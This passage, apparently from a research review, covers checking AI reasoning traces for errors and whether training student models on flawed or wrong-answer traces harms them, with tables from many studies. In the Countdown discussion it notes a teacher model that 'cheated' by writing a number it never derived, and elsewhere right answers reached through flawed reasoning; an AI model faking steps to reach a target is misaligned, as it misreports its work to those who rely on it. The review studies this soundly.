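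A solution can also earn 0.10 for putting an answer in the box and 0.20 for a fraction that the program can parse. It loses 0.25 for breaking a conservation law by more than 5%, but only about 3,100 records have the annotations needed to check this. In one example, the right answer is 19.6 newtons. A solution that answers 42.0 with tidy units and a fraction earns 0.45, while one that answers 19.8, just outside the 1% tolerance, earns 0.25 because it has no fraction. Right answers earn no more than 1 in total, so the bonuses only affect how wrong answers rank against each other.

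The model trained with the plain reward scored 4.9 to 8.9 points higher than the one trained with the bonuses on three of four physics benchmarks with open-ended questions, and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. The comparison used one training run for each reward and did not remove the bonuses one at a time, so it does not show how much the unit bonus contributed.

*Physics-R1* audited training data for overlap with test questions and found 134 near-duplicates in a dataset called SciInstruct. A physics dataset can pass this audit and still contain any of the slips in the gas table.

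### How well models find the first wrong step

A language model can act as a judge without special training. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) gives a judge separate instructions for three kinds of error in physics solutions. The judge checks whether the solution addresses the right question with the right values, whether it applies the right concepts, and whether each calculation is correct. The first check covers errors like the miscopied pressure in the gas table, which all six checks there missed. The judge's prompt also includes an answer. If that answer is wrong, it could mislead the judge, as happened in the study of very hard physics questions.

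*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges and process reward models find errors outside mathematics. The researchers collected 3,595 solutions by 15 models to questions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. For the science questions, the annotators had a degree in the subject. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, either because no two annotators agreed or because the annotators had found no error in a solution with a wrong final answer.

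The table gives F1 scores, calculated as in ProcessBench, which is also the source of the mathematics column. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was the best process reward model overall. VersaPRM was trained on other subjects as well as mathematics.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 48.7 | 40.8 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning | 72.7 | 52.7 | 43.7 |
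| GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning | 80.1 | 67.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with extended reasoning | 84.4 | 69.2 | 56.5 |

Part of the gap between mathematics and science may come from solution length. Solutions average about 7 steps in ProcessBench and nearly 14 in LSR-Ben, where a model therefore has more chances to pick the wrong step as the source of the error. Length does not explain why Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 30 points lower on physics than on mathematics while Gemini scores 15 points lower. A process reward model trained only on mathematics is evidently a poor choice for filtering science traces. VersaPRM's low scores suggest that broader training data alone does not solve the problem.

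Sun and colleagues also measured results by error type across all nine subjects, using the four best process reward models and the four best judges without extended reasoning.

| Type of first error | Exactly located by process reward models | Exactly located by judges | Missed by process reward models | Missed by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 19% | 47% | 67% | 29% |
| Contradicts the question | 27% | 54% | 51% | 22% |
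| Calculation | 23% | 36% | 55% | 36% |
| Logic | 26% | 45% | 51% | 25% |

In the remaining cases, the model flagged an earlier step that was correct. Judges missed calculation errors more often than any other main type. GPT-5.5 missed 43% of them but only 16% of knowledge errors. Calculation errors are also the easiest type for a program to find, so running an arithmetic program alongside a judge should help most in chemistry, where they account for 46.5% of first errors, compared with 18.4% in physics.

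Judges also raise false alarms, so a developer who discards every flagged trace will lose some sound ones. Training a student model to avoid the flagged step will often target the wrong line.

### Looking inside the network

When a network processes a trace, each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict whether the text contains an error. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes on four open models with three to eight billion parameters and also tested one of the models in its reasoning mode.

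One study generated 500 short arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted errors in earlier answers, for a total of 1,400 traces. An error could be a result one too high or ten times too large, a wrong operation, a wrong percentage, or a wrong unit, such as hours instead of minutes. Later steps built on the planted error.

The best probe for each model gave a trace with an error a higher score than a clean one more than 98% of the time (an AUROC above 0.98, where guessing would give 0.5). When the researchers left one kind of error out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the AUROC was 1.00 in every model for wrong units and ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for answers that were one too high. Outside the reasoning mode, none of the models expressed any doubt in its written answers.

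The same probes could not predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong (AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53). This failure matters less for filtering a dataset, where the aim is to find a false step even if the answer is right.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that probes would work as well on real traces. The problems came from only 12 templates, and a program planted the errors, so a probe might learn to recognise unusual numbers or words. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole text, a probe reached about 0.91 at the input layer, before the network had done any processing, so that much of the signal probably comes from the wording alone. The set also has no sign errors, and the earlier study of matrix calculations found that the same few layers produce both right and wrong signs.

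This kind of probe detects that something earlier in the text is wrong but doesn't identify which step. It also needs the model's activations, which companies do not provide for closed models. A developer could have an open model read a closed teacher's traces and probe the open model instead, but Goel and colleagues did not test their probe on traces from another model.

### What the methods cost and how much they cover

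Zi and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes about 0.05 billion arithmetic operations with the program and 14.5 billion with their process reward model, which has seven billion parameters. The real gap is probably wider. A network performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so 14.5 billion operations are about enough to process a single token, and a step may contain dozens.

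| Method | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and unit program (Zi and colleagues) | 0.05 billion operations per step | 94.2% of steps fit its library |
| Process reward model (Zi and colleagues) | 14.5 billion operations per step, probably more | Every step |
| Tests of physical laws (*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*) | A library of laws, matching them to each problem, and a model to translate each solution | Problems whose laws are in the library |
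| Model judge (Sun and colleagues) | One model call per solution, longer with extended reasoning | Every step |
| Linear probe (Goel and colleagues) | One reading of the trace by an open model | The whole trace, without locating the step |
| Human annotators (Sun and colleagues) | About 10 minutes and $2 per person for each solution | Every step, but about 15% of solutions discarded |

The program could not verify 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus, 26.1% in a set of competition problems and 38.5% in geometry. The system relies on the process reward model alone for those operations. For physics problems that depend on a diagram or a spatial argument, the unverified share may be closer to that for geometry than to that for algebra.

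The trace must also already be in the fixed format for the check to take so little compute. Most existing datasets contain ordinary text, which a language model would have to translate first. Generating the translation token by token would take far more compute than the check. The model could also introduce new slips or silently correct old ones, and the program would then be checking a different solution from the one the student trains on.

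A program that takes little compute is still worth running before a process reward model. When Zi and colleagues used their system to choose among possible next steps, the program rejected enough of them to reduce calls to the reward model by 28%.

Having people check every trace is rarely practical. At the rates Sun and colleagues paid, three annotators cost $6 per trace, or $600,000 for a dataset of 100,000. Checking a random sample of 500 would cost $3,000 and would give an estimate of how many errors the automatic methods miss.

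## Does training on wrong traces make the student worse?

Whether any of these checks is worth its price depends on what a flawed trace does to the student that trains on it.

One view is that students copy errors. Supervised fine-tuning makes every token of a trace more probable, so a student that trains on "ΔU = 5.0 + 3.0 = 8.0 kJ" should learn to add the work when it should subtract it. The other view is that the student already learned most of the arithmetic and physics in earlier training, and mainly learns a way of working from the traces, such as listing the known quantities, taking one step at a time, and going back when something looks wrong. An occasional wrong sign would then do little harm, because the rest of the trace still shows the method.

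The loss function allows for both outcomes, depending on how often the same slip recurs. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the traces has a minus sign where the others have a plus, in contexts that the student cannot tell apart. If the student gives the minus sign a probability $q$, its average loss on that token is

$$L(q) = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-q) - \varepsilon \ln q$$

which is lowest when $q = \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the trained student gives the wrong sign a probability of 10%. If it always writes its most probable token, it will write a plus every time and the error disappears. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will make the slip in one trace out of ten, as the teacher did. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, a student that always writes its most probable token makes the slip every time, which is more often than the teacher.

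### Wrong answers against human solutions

Chandra and colleagues trained small students on three kinds of solution. For each training problem, they sampled 64 solutions from Google's Gemma-2-27B and, where possible, kept one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. People wrote the third kind. MATH contains competition problems and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. Countdown, which has no human solutions, asks for a calculation that reaches a target from three or four given numbers, such as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42 = 57. The table gives the highest test accuracy that each student reached during training.

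| Test | Student | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Llama 8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| MATH | Qwen 1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | – | 21% | 38% |
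| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

Training on wrong-answer traces gave better results than training on human solutions for Gemma and Llama, but not for Qwen, which already solved 53% of the MATH problems before training. The lead on MATH is only two points, or ten of the 500 test problems, and it comes from comparing each run's best score, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Averaged over training, Llama scored 15% with the wrong-answer traces and 17% with the human solutions.

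The human solutions were also a weak baseline. Before fine-tuning, Gemma and Llama scored 17% and 19% on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt, the same as after fine-tuning on thousands of human solutions. The GSM8K result is more impressive, with leads of 11 and 20 points from only 594 traces. On short Python programs, models trained on wrong solutions scored 3 to 17 points higher than those trained on human solutions and 2 to 6 points lower than those trained on the teacher's correct ones.

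The gap between wrong-answer and right-answer traces from the same teacher is largest on Countdown, where students trained on the wrong-answer traces scored 16 to 20 points lower. They still did somewhat better than the untrained students, which scored between 6% and 16% with four examples in the prompt. The gap is probably large because the answer to a Countdown problem is the calculation itself, so every right-answer trace shows a successful search, while the wrong-answer traces show searches in which the teacher gave up or cheated. In one wrong-answer trace, the teacher wrote "63 − 6 = 57" without having made a 6 from the numbers it was given.

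### Familiar wording and valid steps

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for why training on wrong-answer traces works. One is that a model's writing resembles what the student would write itself, so the student learns from it more easily. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma's loss per token was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on right-answer traces and 0.58 on wrong-answer traces.

To test this, the researchers had the teacher reword the human solutions without changing their content. The small Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. A nine-billion-parameter Gemma rose from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% when trained on right-answer traces and 32% on wrong-answer traces. Rewording mattered more for that student than whether the answers were right. But familiarity may not explain the gain. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87,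 and the teacher may also have made the explanations clearer.

The other explanation is that many steps in a wrong-answer trace are valid. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers and found only minor problems in 13 of the 20. Of 20 right-answer traces, six had wrong reasoning. In one, a problem about choosing a timetable, the teacher counted the same courses more than once but happened to reach the right total of nine.

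To remove the valid steps, they then told the teacher to write thoroughly flawed solutions, and mixed these with right-answer traces in increasing proportions. One flawed solution calculates the number of lemons needed for four gallons of lemonade by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. The small Gemma's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when a quarter of the traces were flawed, 14% when half were, 12% when three quarters were and 8% when all were. The last figure is below the 12% that Gemma scored with no training and no examples.

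These flawed traces were as familiar to the student as the good ones, with starting losses between 0.55 and 0.59, so familiar wording evidently does not keep bad content from harming a student. Familiarity helps explain why model-written traces train students better than human-written ones, but the harm from flawed traces depends on how much of the reasoning is still sound.

### Slips that stay put and slips that spread

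A trace for the gas problem might contain the line "200 × 0.015 = 2.4" and then continue with the right value, 3.0, or it might carry the 2.4 forward and end at 2.6 kJ. In an early experiment, described in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) tested these two kinds of error separately. They trained a 410-million-parameter student on 20,000 program-written traces that covered arithmetic and finding the median of a list. For local errors, they altered digits after the program had finished a trace. For spreading errors, they altered values while the program was running, so that later steps used the altered values.

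The student tolerated local errors well. It learned to add ten-digit numbers perfectly even when every trace contained errors and 70% of the digits were corrupted, and failed only at 90%. Spreading errors did more damage. Performance on every task collapsed once more than half of the newly calculated values were altered, and in the task of finding a median, the student could not reliably learn to divide by two when more than 30% were altered. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a student can ignore a local error and use the correct steps before it, but that after a spreading error it has nothing reliable to use. They advised developers to filter out traces with spreading errors and to worry less about local ones.

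Corrupted digits also do so little harm because the true digit remains the most common one even when most digits are replaced. If a program replaces 70% of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9, a tenth of the replacements are right by chance, so the true digit appears 37% of the time and each false digit only 7%. By the loss argument above, the true digit stays the student's first choice. If the program replaces all the digits, all ten are equally common and the student can learn nothing from them.

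In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a student with 32 billion parameters on correct and corrupted traces. Before this training, the student averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests. Training on 4,618 correct traces raised the average to 66.3%, and training on the same traces with 70% of their digits randomised still raised it to 62.0%. With all the digits randomised, the average fell to 2.7%. Shuffling two thirds of the reasoning steps, without altering any of them, gave 57.2%, hardly better than before training. They conclude that a student learns more from the structure of the reasoning than from its content. However, they randomised only digits, so plus and minus signs and units stayed as the teacher wrote them.

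Li and colleagues also trained the student on an equal number of wrong-answer traces, and it averaged 63.1%. It improved by a third less than it did with correct traces, but most of that difference comes from three problems in a 30-problem competition.

With a much larger dataset, a student can tolerate a minority of bad traces. In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama on solutions to MATH problems written by a version fifty times its size. Wrong-answer traces made up 10, 20, 40 or 80% of the training set. With at least 256,000 examples, a share of up to 20% did the student little or no harm. In another test, they attached correct solutions to unrelated questions, which gave the student no consistent wrong rule to learn, and it did well even when 40% of the pairs were mismatched.

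Toshniwal and colleagues also tried removing traces that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Judges and reward models discarded 6 to 12% of 128,000 traces, and the student's accuracy stayed between 43.0% and 43.8%, compared with 43.6% without the filter. Only about 60% of the discarded traces they examined were flawed, so the test is weak evidence about what a perfect filter would do. Another result suggests that flawed traces may do harm. The student's accuracy was 7.8 points lower when it learned from its own solutions instead of the large teacher's, with the same number per question. The researchers suspect that the small model more often reached right answers by wrong reasoning, but they did not test this separately.

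### Natural mistakes by a competent teacher

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that training on wrong-answer traces did almost no harm. They had a four-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 right-answer traces and 25,778 wrong-answer ones. They then trained four students on each set separately. On five mathematics tests, the students trained on wrong-answer traces improved 94.7% as much as those trained on right-answer traces. Havrilla and Iyer's evidence suggests that wrong-answer traces should be harmful, because most of them contain spreading errors. A slip changes the final answer only if the later steps carry it through.

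Results varied by model. With the usual loss, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.5% to 29.2% with right-answer traces and to 26.7% with wrong-answer ones, while Qwen3 4B did slightly better with the wrong-answer ones. Yu and colleagues did not match the problems in the two sets. A teacher fails more often on hard problems, so the wrong-answer set has a larger share of them, and hard problems may be more useful for training.

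The researchers also tested the students on the questions used in training. Qwen3 4B answered 13.1% of these correctly before training, 36.4% after training on right-answer traces and 34.6% after training on wrong-answer traces. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen.

In the example Yu and colleagues print, the teacher multiplies a long chain of fractions in which nearly everything cancels. It cancels correctly and correctly explains why this works, but it starts the chain one place too late and gets 503/2 instead of 502. The researchers note that many of their wrong-answer traces are nearly correct in this way. They add that their result may not extend to traces whose reasoning has broken down, and Chandra and colleagues' lemonade traces suggest that it doesn't.

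The student's prior knowledge probably matters too. Havrilla and Iyer's small model had to learn an unfamiliar way of writing out calculations from the traces alone. Yu and colleagues' students had already trained on a lot of mathematics, which they could draw on when a trace was wrong. If this is right, errors will do more harm in a specialised branch of engineering, or with an unusual sign convention, than in school algebra.

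### 361 ways to corrupt a dataset

The most systematic experiment planted errors in good solutions. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on 6,913 solutions to GSM8K problems. To make the errors realistic, they first sorted 601 of the model's own wrong solutions by type. Six types covered 93.5% of them:

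- a miscalculated result
- a number that comes from nowhere
- a wrong operator, such as plus for minus or times for divided by
- a number from the problem used in the wrong place
- an unnecessary extra step
- a missing step

A program then put one type of error into either the first or the last equation of a solution and recalculated everything after it. The researchers varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They also used three pairings of working and answer: both wrong, wrong working with the right answer, and right working with a wrong answer. With six error types, two positions, three pairings and ten shares, there were 360 corrupted settings, plus one with uncorrupted data, for a total of 361.

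The score is the share of test problems that the student solves in at least one of two attempts. It was 43.61% after training on uncorrupted solutions and fell steadily to an average of 13.80% when every solution was corrupted. Before any training, the model had solved 21.99% of the problems in a single attempt, so training on the fully corrupted sets made it worse.

An error in the first equation did more damage than one in the last, which is expected if harm grows with the number of steps an error affects. All six error types lowered the score, but randomly drawn numbers lowered it most slowly. This is consistent with the idea that a student learns consistent errors more readily than random ones. A randomly drawn number differs in every trace, whereas the operator error follows a pattern. When it affects the first equation of every solution, the student always sees plus and minus swapped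 there. The results don't fit this idea perfectly, because miscalculated results are also partly random but did more damage.

### When the working and the answer disagree

Traces with correct working and a wrong answer did the most harm, followed by traces with wrong working and a matching wrong answer. Traces with wrong working and the right answer did the least harm. This order seems odd at first, because the most harmful traces contain only one false line.

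The scoring explains much of why wrong final answers do more harm than wrong reasoning. Misra and colleagues' program checks only the final answer, which it finds after a fixed marker. A student that has learned to solve the problem but write down a different number will therefore always fail, while one that has learned bad reasoning followed by the right number has at least practised ending with right answers. The worst of the 361 settings scored almost zero, 43.57 points below training on the uncorrupted data. Random guesses and half-understood problems should score higher than that.

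An engineering experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, Lin, Patel and Constantinides (2025) trained three student models, each with eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about industrial machines, such as which sensor would reveal a worn bearing. A large model wrote the explanations, and three models chose the answers by vote. In a separate run, the researchers paired the explanations with wrong answers.

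| Student | Before training | Matching answers | Wrong answers attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1% | 51.1% | 37.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 44.0% | 22.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 38.1% | 14.3% |

All three scored lower after training than before. Lin and colleagues conclude that students learn both the reasoning and whether it agrees with the answer. A pipeline can create mismatched traces by accident if a developer overwrites the last line of a teacher's sound working with a wrong answer from the key. That pairing of sound reasoning with a wrong answer did the most harm in both experiments, so discarding the trace would be safer than replacing its answer.

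### What reinforcement learning repaired

Misra and colleagues then trained each fine-tuned student with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. At every level of corruption, the average score recovered to within half a point of the 60.71% reached when the fine-tuning data was uncorrupted. The worst single setting ended 1.83 points below that figure.

Fine-tuning on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, worked better still, reaching 69.30% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning reached only 35.00%. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the student the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning gives it the ability to reason. They suspect that fine-tuning on thousands of full solutions ties the student to one style and limits how much it explores.

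Those eight examples may have helped partly by teaching the student where to put its answer. The program accepts an answer only in a strict format, and the student without fine-tuning wrote badly formatted solutions. With 32 attempts per problem, that student solved 80.1%, and no other starting point scored as much as ten percentage points higher.

Misra and colleagues also report that scores before and after reinforcement learning are almost uncorrelated. This adds little to the finding that students recover, because nearly all of them finish at about 60%, leaving little variation in final scores for starting scores to predict.

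The recovery happened under favourable conditions. The reinforcement learning used the original, correct answer keys, so it rewarded the student for abandoning false steps that led to wrong answers. The problems were grade-school arithmetic with short solutions, and the student was small enough to have a lot of room to improve. Misra and colleagues expect the result to extend to larger models and other subjects but have not tested this.

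The problem is worse in science datasets, where the answer key can contain the same sign slip as the traces, so that the reward reinforces the slip. The AI lab of the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) found that reinforcement learning on noisy data did much worse than on clean data, and worse than rewarding format alone. With several attempts per question, the models trained on noisy data scored below the untrained model. Their reasoning was also 5 to 24% shorter than that of models trained on clean data.

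### Why the results differ

The experiments look less contradictory on a common scale. The table gives the improvement from training only on wrong traces as a share of the improvement from training on right ones. Gemma's starting score was measured with four examples in the prompt.

| Student | Test | Before training | Right traces | Wrong traces | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (Yu and colleagues) | Mathematics | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
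| Llama 3.1 8B (Yu and colleagues) | Mathematics | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (Li and colleagues) | Mathematics | 56.7% | 66.3% | 63.1% | 67% |
| Gemma 2B (Chandra and colleagues) | MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemma 2B (Chandra and colleagues) | Countdown | 6% | 36% | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Lin and colleagues) | Machine faults | 40.1% | 51.1% | 37.8% | None |
| OLMo-2 1B (Misra and colleagues) | GSM8K | At least 22.0% | 43.6% | 13.8% | None |

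Whether wrong traces make the student worse depends on the baseline. Gemma scored 19% on MATH after training on wrong traces, compared with 17% after training on human solutions and 23% after training on the teacher's right-answer traces. For a developer who already has a teacher and an answer key, the comparison with right-answer traces is the relevant one.

The origin of the errors seems to matter most. In the first five rows, all the students improved after training on a teacher's own failed attempts, which go wrong in many different ways and usually contain valid steps. Both students in the last two rows got worse after training on errors that researchers had planted according to a fixed rule. Errors in real datasets are mostly of the first kind, but some follow a pattern, as the planted ones do. For example, a teacher that mixes up two sign conventions for work repeats the mistake across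 traces, and one study of matrix calculations and calculus found about twice as many wrong minus signs as wrong plus signs.

The "wrong" column shows the results of training only on wrong traces, which no developer would do intentionally. Calculations earlier in this report give a range of 0.5% to 15% for the share of wrong answers in a filtered dataset. The 20% used by Toshniwal and colleagues is above that range, so their result should apply within it, at least for mathematics, a strong teacher and a few hundred thousand examples. Their result doesn't show what happens with a rare topic, because a dataset can be 1% wrong overall and still have the wrong sign in most of its traces about, say, the work done by a gas.

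The evidence on the effect of model size is weak. Wrong traces did the most harm to the smallest students, in the experiments by Havrilla and Iyer and by Misra and colleagues, but neither included a larger student for comparison. Studies that did vary the size disagree. In Chandra and colleagues' study, training on wrong-answer traces gave scores four points lower than training on right-answer traces for the smaller Gemma, and two points lower for the larger. When Yu and colleagues used long traces with extended reasoning, the gap was 0.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. None of the students trained on wrong traces in these studies had more than 32 billion parameters.

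### Science problems and inherited habits

Yu and colleagues ran the only one of these studies, apart from the machine-fault experiment, that trained on science questions. They fine-tuned two Qwen students on either right-answer or wrong-answer traces from a public collection, then tested them on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 22.0% with right-answer traces and 24.5% with wrong-answer traces. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 34.8% and 36.4%, respectively.

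The smaller student's result is almost uninformative, because guessing among four options gives 25%. Both students scored about 16% before training, which is worse than guessing, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Part of their improvement came from giving usable answers more often. The larger student's result is more informative and shows no sign of harm, but the difference of 1.6 points is about three questions. The test was also multiple-choice, so the options included the sign and unit of each answer, and a student that had become careless with units could still do well.

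None of these experiments tests whether a student learns a particular recurring sign or unit error from its teacher. Misra and colleagues' operator errors come closest, but that category includes multiplication and division as well as plus and minus. Only one of their 91 miscalculated results has a flipped sign.

Indirect evidence suggests that a student could learn such a habit. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned to continue a learner's flawed working without correcting it. It reached the same wrong answer as the learner 70.2% of the time, more often than any model that was only instructed to do so. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at following a mistake to its conclusion. However, the mistake was already in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that the model would make it on its own.

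### What a final-answer score leaves out

Nearly all of these results count right final answers, so they could miss a habit of making sign errors. If the habit spoiled one answer in fifty, it would lower a GPQA-Diamond score by about four questions, which is within the ordinary variation between tests of this size. If the errors cancelled out, as in the gas trace that gives W as −3.0 kJ and then adds it, the score would not change.

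Misra and colleagues showed that right answers came back after reinforcement learning, but rewarding right answers does not remove every false step. In another group's mathematics experiment, described earlier, about 30% of right answers contained flawed reasoning throughout such training.

Yu and colleagues' test on the training questions has a similar gap. The student gave more right answers after training on wrong ones, but the test does not show how many of its remaining wrong answers, about two thirds of the total, matched those in its training traces.

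Two students with the same score can fail in different ways. Suppose each misses 30 of 100 gas problems. One makes a different slip each time, so a majority vote over several attempts would correct most of them. The other adds the work whenever the gas expands, instead of subtracting it. A majority vote would keep that mistake, and if a developer later used this student as a teacher, the next student would be trained on traces that contain it.

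## Does discarding wrong-answer traces give a better training set?

A teacher model produces both correct and wrong traces, and the developer can keep them all or discard those that fail a check. Discarding leaves a cleaner but smaller set, and the discarded traces are not a random sample.

### The OpenThoughts comparison

Guha and colleagues tested this choice separately in each subject. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers, 16 to each question, and the researchers tried eight ways of choosing which to keep. For each selection, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the chosen answers. They also trained one copy on all 63,200.

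Only two of the filters were meant to select correct answers, and neither used an answer key. In one, GPT-4o-mini picked the answers that matched the most common result among the 16. In the other, it judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives average test scores in percent, with standard errors. "All tests" covers mathematics, science and programming.

| Answers used for training | Mathematics data, mathematics tests | Mathematics data, all tests | Science data, science tests | Science data, all tests |
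|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 ± 0.9 | 41.9 ± 0.4 | 51.9 ± 0.7 | 38.3 ± 0.4 |
| Random half | 64.8 ± 0.9 | 41.6 ± 0.4 | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 36.5 ± 0.4 |
| Agrees with the majority | 62.3 ± 0.8 | 41.0 ± 0.4 | 47.1 ± 0.9 | 35.7 ± 0.5 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 61.4 ± 1.1 | 40.0 ± 0.5 | 46.4 ± 1.0 | 35.6 ± 0.5 |
| Longest 8 of 16 | 63.9 ± 1.4 | 40.5 ± 0.5 | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 37.5 ± 0.3 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 41.1 ± 0.4 | 47.5 ± 0.4 | 36.2 ± 0.5 |
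| Chosen by a simple text classifier | 62.8 ± 1.4 | 40.7 ± 0.5 | 47.7 ± 0.5 | 36.8 ± 0.4 |
| Only English | 63.1 ± 1.0 | 41.1 ± 0.5 | 47.6 ± 0.9 | 37.4 ± 0.4 |
| No long paragraphs | 64.5 ± 0.9 | 38.0 ± 0.4 | 45.7 ± 1.2 | 35.9 ± 0.5 |

On tests in the same subject as the training data, no filter beat keeping a random half of the data. The two correctness filters scored 1.7 to 3.4 points lower than the random half. This is only weak evidence that they did harm, because the gaps are about 1.5 to 2.5 times their standard errors, and scores may vary between runs by more than those errors suggest. The study also reports two different mathematics scores when DeepSeek-R1 is the teacher for the mathematics data, 64.8 in the main text and 62.5 in an appendix.

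Guha and colleagues rate keeping the longest answers as the best filter for science data. It beat keeping a random half by one point in the overall average, but that lead came from the mathematics and programming tests. On the science tests, the two tied at 48.8. When applied to the mathematics data, the same filter scored about a point below a random half overall, so length looks like a poor general rule.

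The clearest difference in the science results is that the student trained on all 63,200 science answers scored 3.1 points higher on the science tests than the best student trained on half as many. Guha and colleagues concluded that filtering answers was not worth the loss of examples. They released 1.2 million examples without filtering the answers: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science.

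They did filter the questions. For science, they kept the ones to which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the longest responses, which raised the science score to 50.9, from 44.6 with randomly chosen questions. Choosing among the answers to those questions did not help.

### What the comparison leaves open

Using sets of equal size lets us compare which answers each filter keeps, but it hides the fact that filtering usually shrinks the set. Only the top row accounts for this reduction, and the student there also had twice as much training. If a developer can generate enough extra answers to make the filtered set as large as the unfiltered one, the random half is the fairer comparison.

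The comparison would also have trouble detecting a modest benefit. If DeepSeek-R1 answered 80% of the questions correctly, a random half of the traces would contain about 6,300 wrong ones, and a perfect filter would remove them all. In the mathematics experiment by Toshniwal and colleagues, training data with 20% wrong solutions did little or no harm, so the benefit of even a perfect filter might be smaller than the standard errors here. The potential benefit would be smaller still if DeepSeek-R1 was right more often.

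These filters were also imperfect. GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker model than DeepSeek-R1, and it judged R1's science solutions without an answer key. The majority filter also changes the mix of questions, because it keeps all 16 answers to a question when they all agree but only six when just six agree. The results are good evidence against simple filters of this kind, but they provide little evidence about a reliable check against trusted answers.

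### Newer results that favour filtering

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, reached a different result with questions from the same project. They used Qwen3 models as both teacher and student, and the models checked their own solutions without an answer key. In one check, the model reconstructs the question from the solution and compares it with the original. In the others, it looks for factual or logical errors and judges whether the solution is correct. The model repeats each check, and a solution must pass every time.

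In programming, the four-billion-parameter student scored lower after training on its own unfiltered solutions than before. The best filtered sets raised its scores on two tests by 4.2 and 6.7 points. Lee and Liang report the same trend in science, with more variation. Using eight solutions per question and five rounds of checking raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 50.8% to 60.4%, but raised the *Humanity's Last Exam* score by only 1.5 points. Four solutions and three rounds raised the latter by 6.2 points.

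Strict checks also need many candidate solutions because they can reject correct ones. Five rounds of checking produce 15 verdicts per solution. If a correct solution has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it has only a 46% chance of passing all 15. Lee and Liang found that a strict filter could leave too little training data when there were few candidates.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model that is its own teacher has nothing new to copy. If $y$ is a solution sampled from the student's own probabilities $p_\theta$, the average gradient of its log-probability at the start of training is

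$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Unfiltered samples therefore don't push the student in any particular direction on average, so the training signal has to come from the filter. This is only approximately true of Lee and Liang's samples, because their settings favoured likely tokens. A smaller student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces can learn from the way they are written, even when nobody has checked them.

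Training on a teacher's traces can still lower a student's score even when every trace has a right answer. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), the researchers took 3,000 questions in physics, chemistry and biology and kept only traces with right answers. Training on the teacher's traces lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA-Diamond score by 5.11%. When the teacher and the student wrote the traces together, the score rose by 2.72%. Both sets had passed the answer filter, so the difference most likely came from how closely the writing resembled the student's own.

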